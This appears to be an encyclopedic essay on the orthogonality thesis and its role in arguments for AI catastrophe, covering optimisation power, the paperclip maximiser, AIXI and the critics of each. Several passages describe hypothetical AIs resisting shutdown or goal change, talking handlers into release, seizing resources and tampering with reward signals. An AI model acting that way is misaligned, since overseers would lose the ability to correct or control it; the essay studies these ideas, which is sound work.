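# Optimisation power and alien goals: the orthogonality thesis in arguments for AI catastrophe, and its critics

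## The argument from optimisation power to catastrophe

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the thesis under that name in 2012. The name comes from geometry, where "orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, the thesis is that nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist.

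The orthogonality thesis matters outside philosophy mainly because it is a step in a well-known argument about artificial intelligence. The argument is roughly that a machine could become far better than people at getting what it wants, while wanting something that people have no use for, and that people would then lose out to it. Moral realists, who think that there are moral facts, have replied that an intelligent enough agent would come to know those facts and act on them. Other critics doubt that intelligence is a separate quantity that can be combined with any goal, or think that growing intelligence would itself change an agent's goals, though not in human directions. How much each objection weakens the argument depends on which step it challenges.

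### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued in the blog post *Optimization* (2008) that a debate about machines that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale needs only the idea of a powerful optimisation process. This idea leaves out most of what people associate with the word "intelligence", from consciousness to exam results. If a program's actions wiped out humanity, it would be no comfort that the program was "not really intelligent".

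Optimisation power, then, is how strongly an agent can steer the world towards outcomes that rank high in some given ordering. Yudkowsky put a number on it in that post and again, a month later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). List every outcome that could have come about, and rank the list by the agent's preferences. Find the outcome that did come about. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high (the actual outcome counts itself) and divide by the length of the list. The result is the chance that a blind pick from the list would have done as well. Since these chances are usually tiny, Yudkowsky took logarithms:

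optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Each further bit halves the size of the target. Twenty bits means hitting a target of about one in a million.

A row of ten switches, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements. Suppose one agent wants as many switches on as possible. If it gets all ten on, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because only one arrangement in 1,024 ranks that high. If it gets nine on, eleven arrangements do at least as well, and the figure drops to about 6.5 bits. A second agent, which wants as many switches off as possible, exerts 10 bits if it gets all ten off. So does a third agent that most wants the switches to alternate, starting with on, and gets that arrangement. Reaching the single best of 1,024 outcomes is worth 10 bits under any ranking, so we can't tell from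 the figure alone which ranking the agent had. Having every switch on is a complete success for the first agent but scores zero bits for the second.

The measure requires a ranking of outcomes, but one can invent a ranking to fit any result. For any sequence of thirty coin flips, one can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky proposed crediting a system with preferences only where doing so improves prediction. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves, which is a good reason to treat it as steering towards wins.

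Readers of the two posts also noticed that the number ignores effort. One remarked that wealth, too, lets people achieve unlikely things, and another that exhaustive search would usually rank as the best method if nobody counted the time it takes. To measure intelligence, Yudkowsky suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, so that intelligence becomes *efficient* optimisation over many domains. This is close to what philosophers in this debate call instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. The raw number of bits is often more relevant to the argument about catastrophe, since it makes little difference to the people in a machine's way whether it prevails through cleverness or through money. Yudkowsky granted that nobody can calculate this number exactly outside small formal problems.

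The formula works with any ranking because Yudkowsky defined it that way, so it does not prove the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns whether a mind could have both a given ranking and enormous power to satisfy it. A moral realist can accept the whole calculation and still deny that such a mind could exist.

### Final and instrumental goals

The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom wrote that it seemed "perfectly possible" for such a being to have a single, completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can.

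Making paperclips is this machine's final goal. Its other goals are instrumental, meaning that it pursues them because they help it achieve something else. They include getting steel, electricity and factories, and forming an accurate picture of what its owners are likely to do next. The machine would give up steel if it found a better material, but it would resist anyone who tried to make it give up paperclips. This is because it assesses a change of goal by the goal it has now, and a future version of itself that cared about staplers would make fewer paperclips.

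Catastrophe does not require anyone to intend harm. In Bostrom's story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The paperclip example is a caricature, in which the machine has one goal, no limit on it and nothing to weigh against it. Bostrom noted that people have competing drives and may have no top goal at all, so the reasoning about protecting one's goal need not apply to them. It applies to a machine with a definite, explicit top goal. Nobody writes such a goal into today's language models, which acquire their dispositions in training, so applying the paperclip story to them requires further argument.

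### The argument step by step

Different writers cut the argument up differently. Five premises are enough to show where it could fail:

1. People can build a superintelligence, and sooner or later probably will.
2. Its level of intelligence would not settle what its final goals are.
3. The final goals of a superintelligence that people actually built would probably be alien, meaning that their full achievement would contain little that humans value.
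4. An agent with alien goals would have reason to take control or resources from humans.
5. A superintelligence that tried to do this would succeed.

If all five premises hold, building a superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe. But doubts about the premises add up. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. So a person can find every premise likely and still expect things to go well, though a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be alarming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this kind of estimate for a closely related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave rough probabilities to six premises and arrived at an initial figure of about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070.

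The case for feasibility is mostly that there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. MIRI argues in *The Problem* (2024) that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, whereas an AI can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. It also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch and could beat any human within three days. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so this is evidence that the human level is not much of a barrier within one task, but less direct evidence about general ability. Some sceptics dispute feasibility. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), lists this as one way to resist Carlsmith's argument, but instead criticises its reasoning about power.

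The last premise, that the machine would win, gets less discussion than it should. Bostrom thought in 2003 that a superintelligence might well have no rival, since it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. Even one confined to an isolated computer with a text screen, he thought, might talk its handlers into letting it out. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 and published by Oxford University Press in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that humans came to dominate lions and wolves without impressive claws, teeth or armour. The objection that intelligence is no match for a gun overlooks the fact that intelligence produced guns.

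That comparison is suggestive, but guns were developed by many people over many generations. A reader of *Optimization* made nearly this objection in the comments, saying they might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a wooden bicycle if alone on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. A superintelligence, though, would have human knowledge to draw on, and Bostrom had already noted that software minds cost almost nothing to copy, so it might be more like a large population of geniuses than a single one. How fast such a population could gain control of physical things is still an empirical question, which the orthogonality thesis does not help to answer.

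### Separable, alien, hostile

Three terms help to distinguish the middle steps of the argument. Goals are *separable* from intelligence if an agent of a given intelligence could have any of a great many goals. This is a claim about which agents are possible. A goal is *alien* if its full achievement contains little that humans value. Saying that a real system would have such a goal is a prediction about what developers will produce. An agent is *hostile*, as the term is used here, if its goals give it reason to act against humans, whether or not it feels anything about them. Yudkowsky observed, in a challenge to the economist Bryan Caplan, who is sceptical about the danger, that a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but you consist of atoms that it could make into paperclips. Caplan (2016) quoted and answered the challenge.

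Separability alone does not imply hostility, because it equally allows for a benevolent machine. In the same paragraph as the paperclip example, Bostrom wrote that there is nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, with no desire to revolt. Such a machine would guard its goal for the same reason the paperclip maximiser guards its own, just as a friend who cares about you does not want to become someone who would hurt you. People who hope to build a safe superintelligence rely on something like separability themselves, since designers could not choose a machine's goals if its intelligence determined them.

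Accepting the thesis commits one to little. In his reply, Caplan agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice". One can grant that and still think developers will manage to make them nice, much as one can grant that bridges do not stand up automatically and still think engineers can build ones that do.

Strictly speaking, the prediction of alien goals already implies the second premise, since whatever will probably happen must be possible. The premise matters because it counters the idea that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see what is good and pursue it. Even if that idea is wrong, proponents still have to show that the machine's goals would go wrong.

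Yudkowsky's chapter describes a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny circle in one corner. The size of the map is a good reason not to assume that a machine will resemble us, but a new mind would almost certainly fall outside the circle only if developers picked minds at random. Yudkowsky knew that they do not. He notes in the same chapter that civil engineers need not predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30-ton vehicles, only design one bridge that does. How likely a machine is to have alien goals depends on how developers choose from the map and how well they understand what they are choosing.

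Summaries of the argument often skip this step. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the central argument of Bostrom's 2014 book, bases the takeover on three theses: a superintelligence could bring all resources on Earth under its control, its abilities do not determine its goals, and it would want resources whatever its goals were. The map mentions that those goals would be non-human only when it describes the takeover itself. Bostrom had already given a reason to expect non-human goals in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that an AI with a simple goal, like counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. A footnote in the same paper warns that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether arbitrary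 or respectful of humans.

Alien goals and hostility can also occur separately. An agent that wanted only to switch itself off at once would have an alien goal but no conflict with anyone. Conversely, Bostrom worried in 2003 about a superintelligence that faithfully serves only the small group that commissioned it. Its goals would be human, but it might still be very dangerous to everyone else.

### From Bostrom's paperclips to a popular book

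Most parts of this argument had been published by 2008. Bostrom's 2003 paper described a machine with an arbitrary goal, a resistance to changing that goal, and no rival. Yudkowsky's chapter warned against assuming that other minds work like ours, and the two blog posts supplied the measure of optimisation power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless, because advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources "unless explicitly counteracted". When he presented the paper in his *AGI-08 Talk* that March, he gave the example of a chess robot that will try to stop people from turning it off because it can't play chess while it is off.

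Bostrom's 2012 paper presented both halves of the argument together, as the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. The paper credits Omohundro's work as pioneering. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, centres on these two theses. Its eighth chapter discusses whether doom is the default outcome. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) called that chapter the most important in the book, but predicted that critics would find weak points in its reasoning.

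In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general readership. AI Frontiers (2025) summarises the book as arguing that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who oppose the book's argument, wrote that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, named three questions that the book leaves unsettled, including how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend and whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Orthogonality is not among the three. Yet the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who urged people to read the book, called the thesis one of the "crucial underpinnings" of its case in a blog post with the same title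 as the book. He was about to debate Soares on that point.

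## What the orthogonality thesis claims, in weaker and stronger forms

People who argue about the orthogonality thesis sometimes mean different claims by it. Most start from two sentences Bostrom wrote in 2012. The first is "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." The second is the plainer version given earlier, with "in principle" added.

### Bostrom's caveats

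The words "possible" and "in principle" limit the thesis to what could exist. The phrase "more or less any" allows exceptions, and Bostrom named a few. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold very complex motives, or the processing power to use them in its decisions, and motives it couldn't use would hardly be its own. A mind that could modify itself and had "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing mostly concern simple systems, so they do little to weaken an argument about superintelligence.

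Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at predicting and planning, which doesn't require rational goals. He illustrated this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be brilliant at arranging his life around it. Showing that a goal is irrational therefore doesn't count against the thesis unless having that goal also makes an agent worse at predicting and planning.

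Bostrom's footnote about practical difficulty applies even to designers who already know how to build the intelligence, because that knowledge alone would not enable them to give the machine a goal of their choosing.

Critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than Bostrom's. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as "highly unrealistic" because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, whereas evolved organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept that this is true of every animal that has ever lived, because he denied only that intelligence and values have to be connected in every possible agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is closer to his meaning when it says that skill at means-ends reasoning "doesn't guarantee" that a system has any particular final goal.

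### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but conceded that, "taken literally", it is false. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who want you to be less efficient. He also excluded goals that are so long, or take so much time to check, that no agent could work with them. He dropped the idea of agents varying "freely" because it suggests movement, and he wanted a claim about which agents can exist. Since anyone can make an agent less intelligent, the thesis needs defending only for highly intelligent ones. His revised claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of "feasible complexity" and does not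 refer to the agent's intelligence.

"Can exist" is still ambiguous, since an agent might be possible in theory but beyond anything people could build. Armstrong thought he had direct evidence for the theoretical claim but had not proved the practical one. He argued that, for agents people could build, high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what final goals they could have.

An opponent can deny this in two ways. The weaker claim, which Armstrong called Incompleteness, is that large categories of goals are impossible for any superintelligence that people could design. The stronger claim, which he called Convergence, is that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range humans already have. He admitted that his arguments work better against Convergence than against Incompleteness.

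### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Yudkowsky defined a weak and a strong form in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. In the weak form, an arbitrarily intelligent agent with almost any goal is possible. In the strong form, creating such an agent is also no harder than computing its goal.

If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as an equally able being that made them for money. The weak form could be true even if the strong form is false, because a paperclip maximiser could exist but be less intelligent than a superintelligence working for pay. For example, it might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the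 blind spot might make it less intelligent.

Yudkowsky tried not to make the strong form true by definition. He counts only the search for actions that would achieve a goal as part of the difficulty of "computing" it. If agents had special trouble staying committed to making paperclips, or building successors that shared that commitment, but had no such trouble with kindness, he would count that against the thesis. A single design that can't hold some goals would not refute the thesis, which requires only that some other design can. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to care about making diamonds.

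Jessica Taylor, who rejects the strong form, turned it into a rough equation about the length of computer programs:

code length of agent ≈ code length of intelligence + code length of goal + a constant

The constant stands for the code that connects the two parts, and it is the same for every pairing. If some goals needed extra code to work with a certain kind of intelligence, the equation would fail. Taylor uses length because longer programs are less likely on standard theoretical assumptions. If each extra bit halved a program's probability, a goal ten bits longer than another would be about a thousand times less likely, and the equation implies that this ratio would be the same at every level of intelligence. Developers do not pick programs at random, so this calculation does not predict what they will build.

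Yudkowsky gave the thesis a 99% probability of being true, which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought was far too confident. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the two tried to settle what would count as the thesis failing. Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximiser should be able to reach, say, 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated, but he thought 99% was too high even for a standard of 50% efficiency.

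A small gap might not matter much. Christiano sketched a race between two projects whose productivity varies a lot by luck, in which a 5% handicap lowers a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. More worryingly, he guessed that if orthogonality fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. For example, powerful systems might be able to reliably pursue only goals about their own sensory data. The strong form would then be false, and building a safe superintelligence would be harder than if it were true.

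Two other distinctions are easy to confuse with Yudkowsky's. *orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post, separates the claim that people could design a machine for any goal from the claim that one finished machine could switch between goals while running. Only the first claim is part of the orthogonality thesis. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) calls the thesis "weak" if it says that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal works in at least one environment, and "strong" if it says that almost every pairing works in every environment. For instance, an agent with an unpopular goal might do well alone but have good reason to abandon that goal among stronger agents that would punish the agent for it. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they count only against this strong thesis.

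### Hard cases

A first test case is an agent that wants to be less intelligent. Bostrom and Armstrong both thought that it would not stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong added that it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. A designer could still, in principle, give this goal to a machine that was already highly intelligent, and the machine would have both the intelligence and the goal until it acted on the goal. The weak form therefore holds in this case if it only requires that the combination can exist at a given moment, but fails if the combination has to last. The argument for catastrophe requires goals that last at least until the agent gains control.

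Armstrong gave a stranger example of the same kind, in which an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth that a particular reasoner cannot prove. If the agent became that being, it would be unable to prove the statement.

Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to do this, even if offered a fortune, because the hash is a 512-bit number that changes unpredictably with the slightest change in the data. The goal is short to write down, so it adds little to the length of the agent in Taylor's equation. But it is hopeless in Yudkowsky's terms, and the strong form of the thesis is only that an agent is no harder to realise than its goal. An agent with this goal might be excellent at physics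 and at gathering resources, yet have almost no optimisation power.

Armstrong and Yudkowsky disagree less about self-contradictory goals than they first seem to. Yudkowsky's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do for any payment. Armstrong considered the goal of disproving modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer B from A and "if A then B". He called this "a perfectly fine goal", since the agent would soon see that it amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. But an agent can have a goal without being able to achieve it. The examples also differ in what the agent can do. An agent that is not quite certain of classical logic can still try to disprove modus ponens. If it wants the number of apples to be both even and odd, it can see at once that every outcome fails equally, so its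 goal gives it no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Armstrong also imagined a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. If any ranking of outcomes counts as a goal, nearly all goals are too long to store. Even for the row of ten switches described earlier, singling out one ranking of the arrangements from all the possible rankings takes about 8,800 bits, or roughly a kilobyte. A row of 300 switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ arrangements, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical memory could hold a typical ranking of them. An agent can hold only rankings that have a short description, such as "as many switches on as possible".

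"More or less any final goal" can therefore only mean more or less any goal that can be stated at reasonable length. Making paperclips easily qualifies, so this limit doesn't weaken the argument for catastrophe. But a machine's goal is not a random draw from all mathematically possible goals, since almost none of those could be the goal of any machine. Christiano pointed out that an agent could hold a long goal indirectly, by wanting "whatever is written in the envelope over there". He suspected that this would still be somewhat less efficient than having a very simple goal.

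### From possible to probable

Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, accused people in effective altruism of defending one claim and relying on another. When challenged, they defend the claim that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any motives. At other times they write as if this gave AI a substantial chance of being unfriendly. Some go further and treat intelligence and motives as almost wholly independent, so that a machine with acceptable goals would be a fluke. Cooper found a substantial chance of unfriendly AI plausible but thought the claim needed its own evidence.

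The complaint is sound, because something can be possible and still be unlikely. People can drive a car to almost any address in the country, but on most nights it is parked at its owner's home. It is less clear how many people make the mistake. Cooper ran two small polls on what the thesis implies. In one, 14 of 16 people chose "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. With so few people and such different results, the polls are evidence of confusion at most. Cooper also found the mistake in a published paper on emergency food supplies, which called an AI's goals "essentially arbitrary" and cited Bostrom's paper.

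Bostrom's paper does not support that reading. Besides the footnote, it discusses how to predict what a superintelligence would want, and the first method is to find out who is building it and what goals they intend. This would make no sense if goals were independent of everything one could know about a machine. He concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom. He also made a claim about likelihood, or something close to one, when he said simple goals would be easier to build in than human-like values. In his 2014 book he inferred from this that, without a special effort, the first superintelligence might have a simple or random goal. That inference does not rest on the orthogonality thesis. The claim about ease needs more support than the sentence or two it gets in the 2012 paper, and a hurried reader could easily think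 the thesis provides it.

The criticism applies slightly better to Armstrong. Cooper thought that Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" would naturally suggest that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any set of motives. A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly called this unfair, because a constraint limits what can happen and Armstrong wrote of goals an agent "could" have. Armstrong also wrote that real developers would probably aim at "a narrow target in the space of goals", and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning. But he concluded that anyone who wants to know a machine's goals must work them out directly, because "there are no shortcuts", and that goes beyond what he argued. High intelligence might be evidence about goals even if every combination is possible, just as being a surgeon is excellent evidence that someone washes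 their hands, though it does not guarantee it. Cooper noted a similar gap in Armstrong's case against Convergence. Armstrong argued against the view that all superintelligences would end up with similar goals, but left open whether most of them would.

Yudkowsky writes in his Arbital entry that orthogonality "says nothing" about whether an AI researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice machine. His challenge to Caplan is more open to the charge. In it, he listed orthogonality, instrumental convergence and rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem to solve. A commenter on Cooper's post objected that this shows only that AI systems would not *necessarily* have good goals, which is compatible with good goals being easy to achieve. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's next sentence begins "But there are further reasons", and the first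 replied that they had not seen it.

If the thesis is only about possibility, it may be of little use. A reader of the Arbital entry suspected that people defend a version that is true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible. The reader's example was circular preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders exclude these from the possible goals of a powerful agent, so a better understanding of intelligence might exclude others too. If "any goal" just means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is empty. Yudkowsky answered that the arguments that rely on the thesis still work without circular preferences, because both a friendly machine and a paperclip maximiser would remain possible.

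The AI researcher Nora Belrose has called the thesis trivial, false or meaningless, depending on how one reads it. A reply, *contra nora belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial*, gives Yudkowsky as an example of someone who needed to hear the supposedly trivial version. He once argued for building a superintelligence as soon as possible because it would work out the meaning of life and act on it, but he dropped the argument when he realised it might not. The possibility claim is useful against the view that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it can't be used to estimate risk because, as one commenter on the reply observed, it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

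Many recent critics accept the weak form but dispute other claims. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a blog post from April 2026, grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that its goal would last through realistic training, self-modification and competition. It predicts that the winners will value intelligence itself. Taylor expects growing intelligence to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. Some moral realists expect growing intelligence to lead to moral goals, which contradicts the weak form only if they mean that it always would.

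| Thesis | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | For almost any goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal is possible. | A large class of ordinary goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
| Strong form | Such an agent is no harder to realise than its goal is to compute. | A goal that is easy to pursue for pay but handicaps any agent that has it as a final goal |
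| Probability claim | The systems people actually build are likely to have goals unlike ours. | Methods that reliably give advanced systems the goals their developers intend |
| Convergence on morality | Sufficiently intelligent agents come to have moral goals. | A highly intelligent agent that understands morality and ignores it |
| Convergence on intelligence itself | Agents that improve themselves and compete come to value intelligence for its own sake. | Agents that keep narrow goals as they improve, and still win |
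| Partial entanglement | Growing intelligence changes some of an agent's values, but not towards one shared set. | Agents whose values stay fixed while their picture of the world changes |

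## Why a highly capable agent could have almost any goal

The weak form of the orthogonality thesis claims that an extremely intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The simplest way to show this is to give a design for such an agent that leaves the goal to be filled in. Such a design exists on paper, though nobody could build it. Defenders also appeal to the variety of human motives, to what people would do for money, to the difference between beliefs and desires, and to the number of possible minds.

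### A design with a blank space for the goal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the design, called AIXI, in 2000. AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it does something, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is just a number. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by the end of its life. Since it starts out knowing nothing about the world, it considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It trusts short programs more than long ones and discards any program that contradicts what it has seen. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the whole agent in one line:

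aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" or "Σ" ranges over the symbols in round brackets after it: actions a, observations o with rewards r, and programs q. The formula is easiest to read from the right. A program ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The last sum includes only programs that fit the past and would produce the future under consideration. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle, k, to the last one, m. Because max and Σ alternate, AIXI looks ahead somewhat as a chess program does, choosing its best action at each step and averaging over the observations and rewards that could follow.

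Suppose AIXI has one action left, and only two programs fit everything it has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program is correct, pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 and pressing the right button gives 0. If the longer one is correct, left gives 0 and right gives 5. Pressing left is then worth 8/9 on average and pressing right 5/9, so AIXI presses left. If the sign of every reward is reversed, left is worth −8/9 and right −5/9, so AIXI presses right, even though it considers the same programs, gives them the same weights and searches in the same way.

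The goal appears only inside the square brackets, and what goes there need not be a sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced the sum with a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each possible history of actions and observations. They proved that a best way of acting exists whenever this function is continuous, which means roughly that very late events have very little effect on the number. Without continuity, there may be no best way to act. In their example, an agent that first presses a button at step t gets 1 − 1/t, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This exception matters little, because an agent that presses the button at step 1,000 still gets 0.999.

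Armstrong based his first argument on AIXI. One can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, and he called AIXI "the theoretically best agent there is" among agents that maximise such signals. However, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI does best only on average across all computable worlds, with simple worlds counting for more. The average also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI stick to almost any routine, because it assigns a high probability to getting zero reward for ever if it departs from that routine. Their proof doesn't depend on what the rewards are for, so a bad choice would impair a benevolent AIXI as badly as a malevolent one. AIXI is therefore a less perfect standard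 of intelligence than Armstrong suggested, but its flaw does not tie intelligence to particular goals.

### From AIXI to an agent that could exist

AIXI cannot run on any computer. At best, a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, with no way to tell when they had settled. Cruder approximations can run, and Hutter reports that one learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. But Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

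Armstrong tried to get from the impossible agent to a possible one with a thought experiment. He imagined a super-agent like AIXI, with all its impractical resources, that had to design an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish the super-agent's goals. The super-agent would design the most effective one it could. Since that AI could exist, the argument doesn't depend on the super-agent being possible.

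This ingenious argument makes it plausible that every goal has a best physically possible agent, but it doesn't show how capable that agent would be. If every real agent with a certain goal were limited, the super-agent would design the least limited one. It might find that the best way to get paperclips is to build a machine with a different goal that makes paperclips in exchange. Armstrong's conclusion follows "if the super-agent can succeed", and someone who denies the thesis will deny that it can.

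Christiano made a related point in the comments on the Arbital entry, where he argued that the only robust argument for the thesis was that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal, and that this doesn't bear on efficiency. Yudkowsky replies in the entry itself that there is no known reason why one could scale the design down to a realistic size for an agent that maximises worthwhile happiness but not for one that maximises paperclips. Asking a critic for such a reason is fair, but the lack of a known one isn't very reassuring when the designs are so far from practical. The most advanced designs Yudkowsky could cite in 2017, which can reason about themselves, needed computing time that grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential.

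AIXI also treats itself as outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain that a real agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't hold even one complete and detailed hypothesis about that world. It is also made of parts that can change or break. AIXI cannot consider the possibility of meeting another AIXI, because it considers only worlds a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI.

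Researchers have repaired some of this. According to Genewein and colleagues, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out a framework in which an agent can reason about worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. An earlier version of AIXI from researchers at MIRI also addresses the problem, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that it still assumes unlimited computation. More direct repairs can fail unexpectedly. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that assumes the same rules produce its actions and its observations. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, this agent never learns to predict a world that repeats each action back to it. A standard adjustment to the probabilities fixes this failure for worlds without randomness.

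None of these difficulties obviously favours one goal over another. But AIXI is outside the world and never has to protect its goal from damage or from changes it makes to itself, so it can't show that every goal would survive in an agent inside the world.

### Reward is not the goal

The third problem with AIXI is the most serious for Armstrong's use of it, because it concerns the blank space itself. Suppose someone rewards AIXI for every paperclip. Its final goal is the reward, not the paperclips, so tampering with the device that counts them would do just as well if it produced the same number. An AIXI rewarded for curing diseases would likewise aim for high numbers, not healthy people. Changing what earns the reward changes the agent's instrumental goals but not its final goal, so a thousand versions of AIXI with different reward schemes would all be examples of the same final goal.

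Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the worry precise with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarises their argument. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, 1 the highest reward per step, and r the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, the agent will prefer the box once P passes about 83%, and it can become more certain that the box exists by exploring.

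A small experiment in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had the same result. An agent could choose among 20 states, each of which combined one of five real situations with one of four ways of reporting the reward: accurately, with the sign reversed, always as −3, or always as 3. The agent that maximised reward always chose a state that reported 3. Another agent maximised utility and could choose only from a restricted set of actions, which under most settings led only to states with accurate reporting. Much of the difference between the agents came from this restriction, so the experiment is better evidence of the problem than of a general solution.

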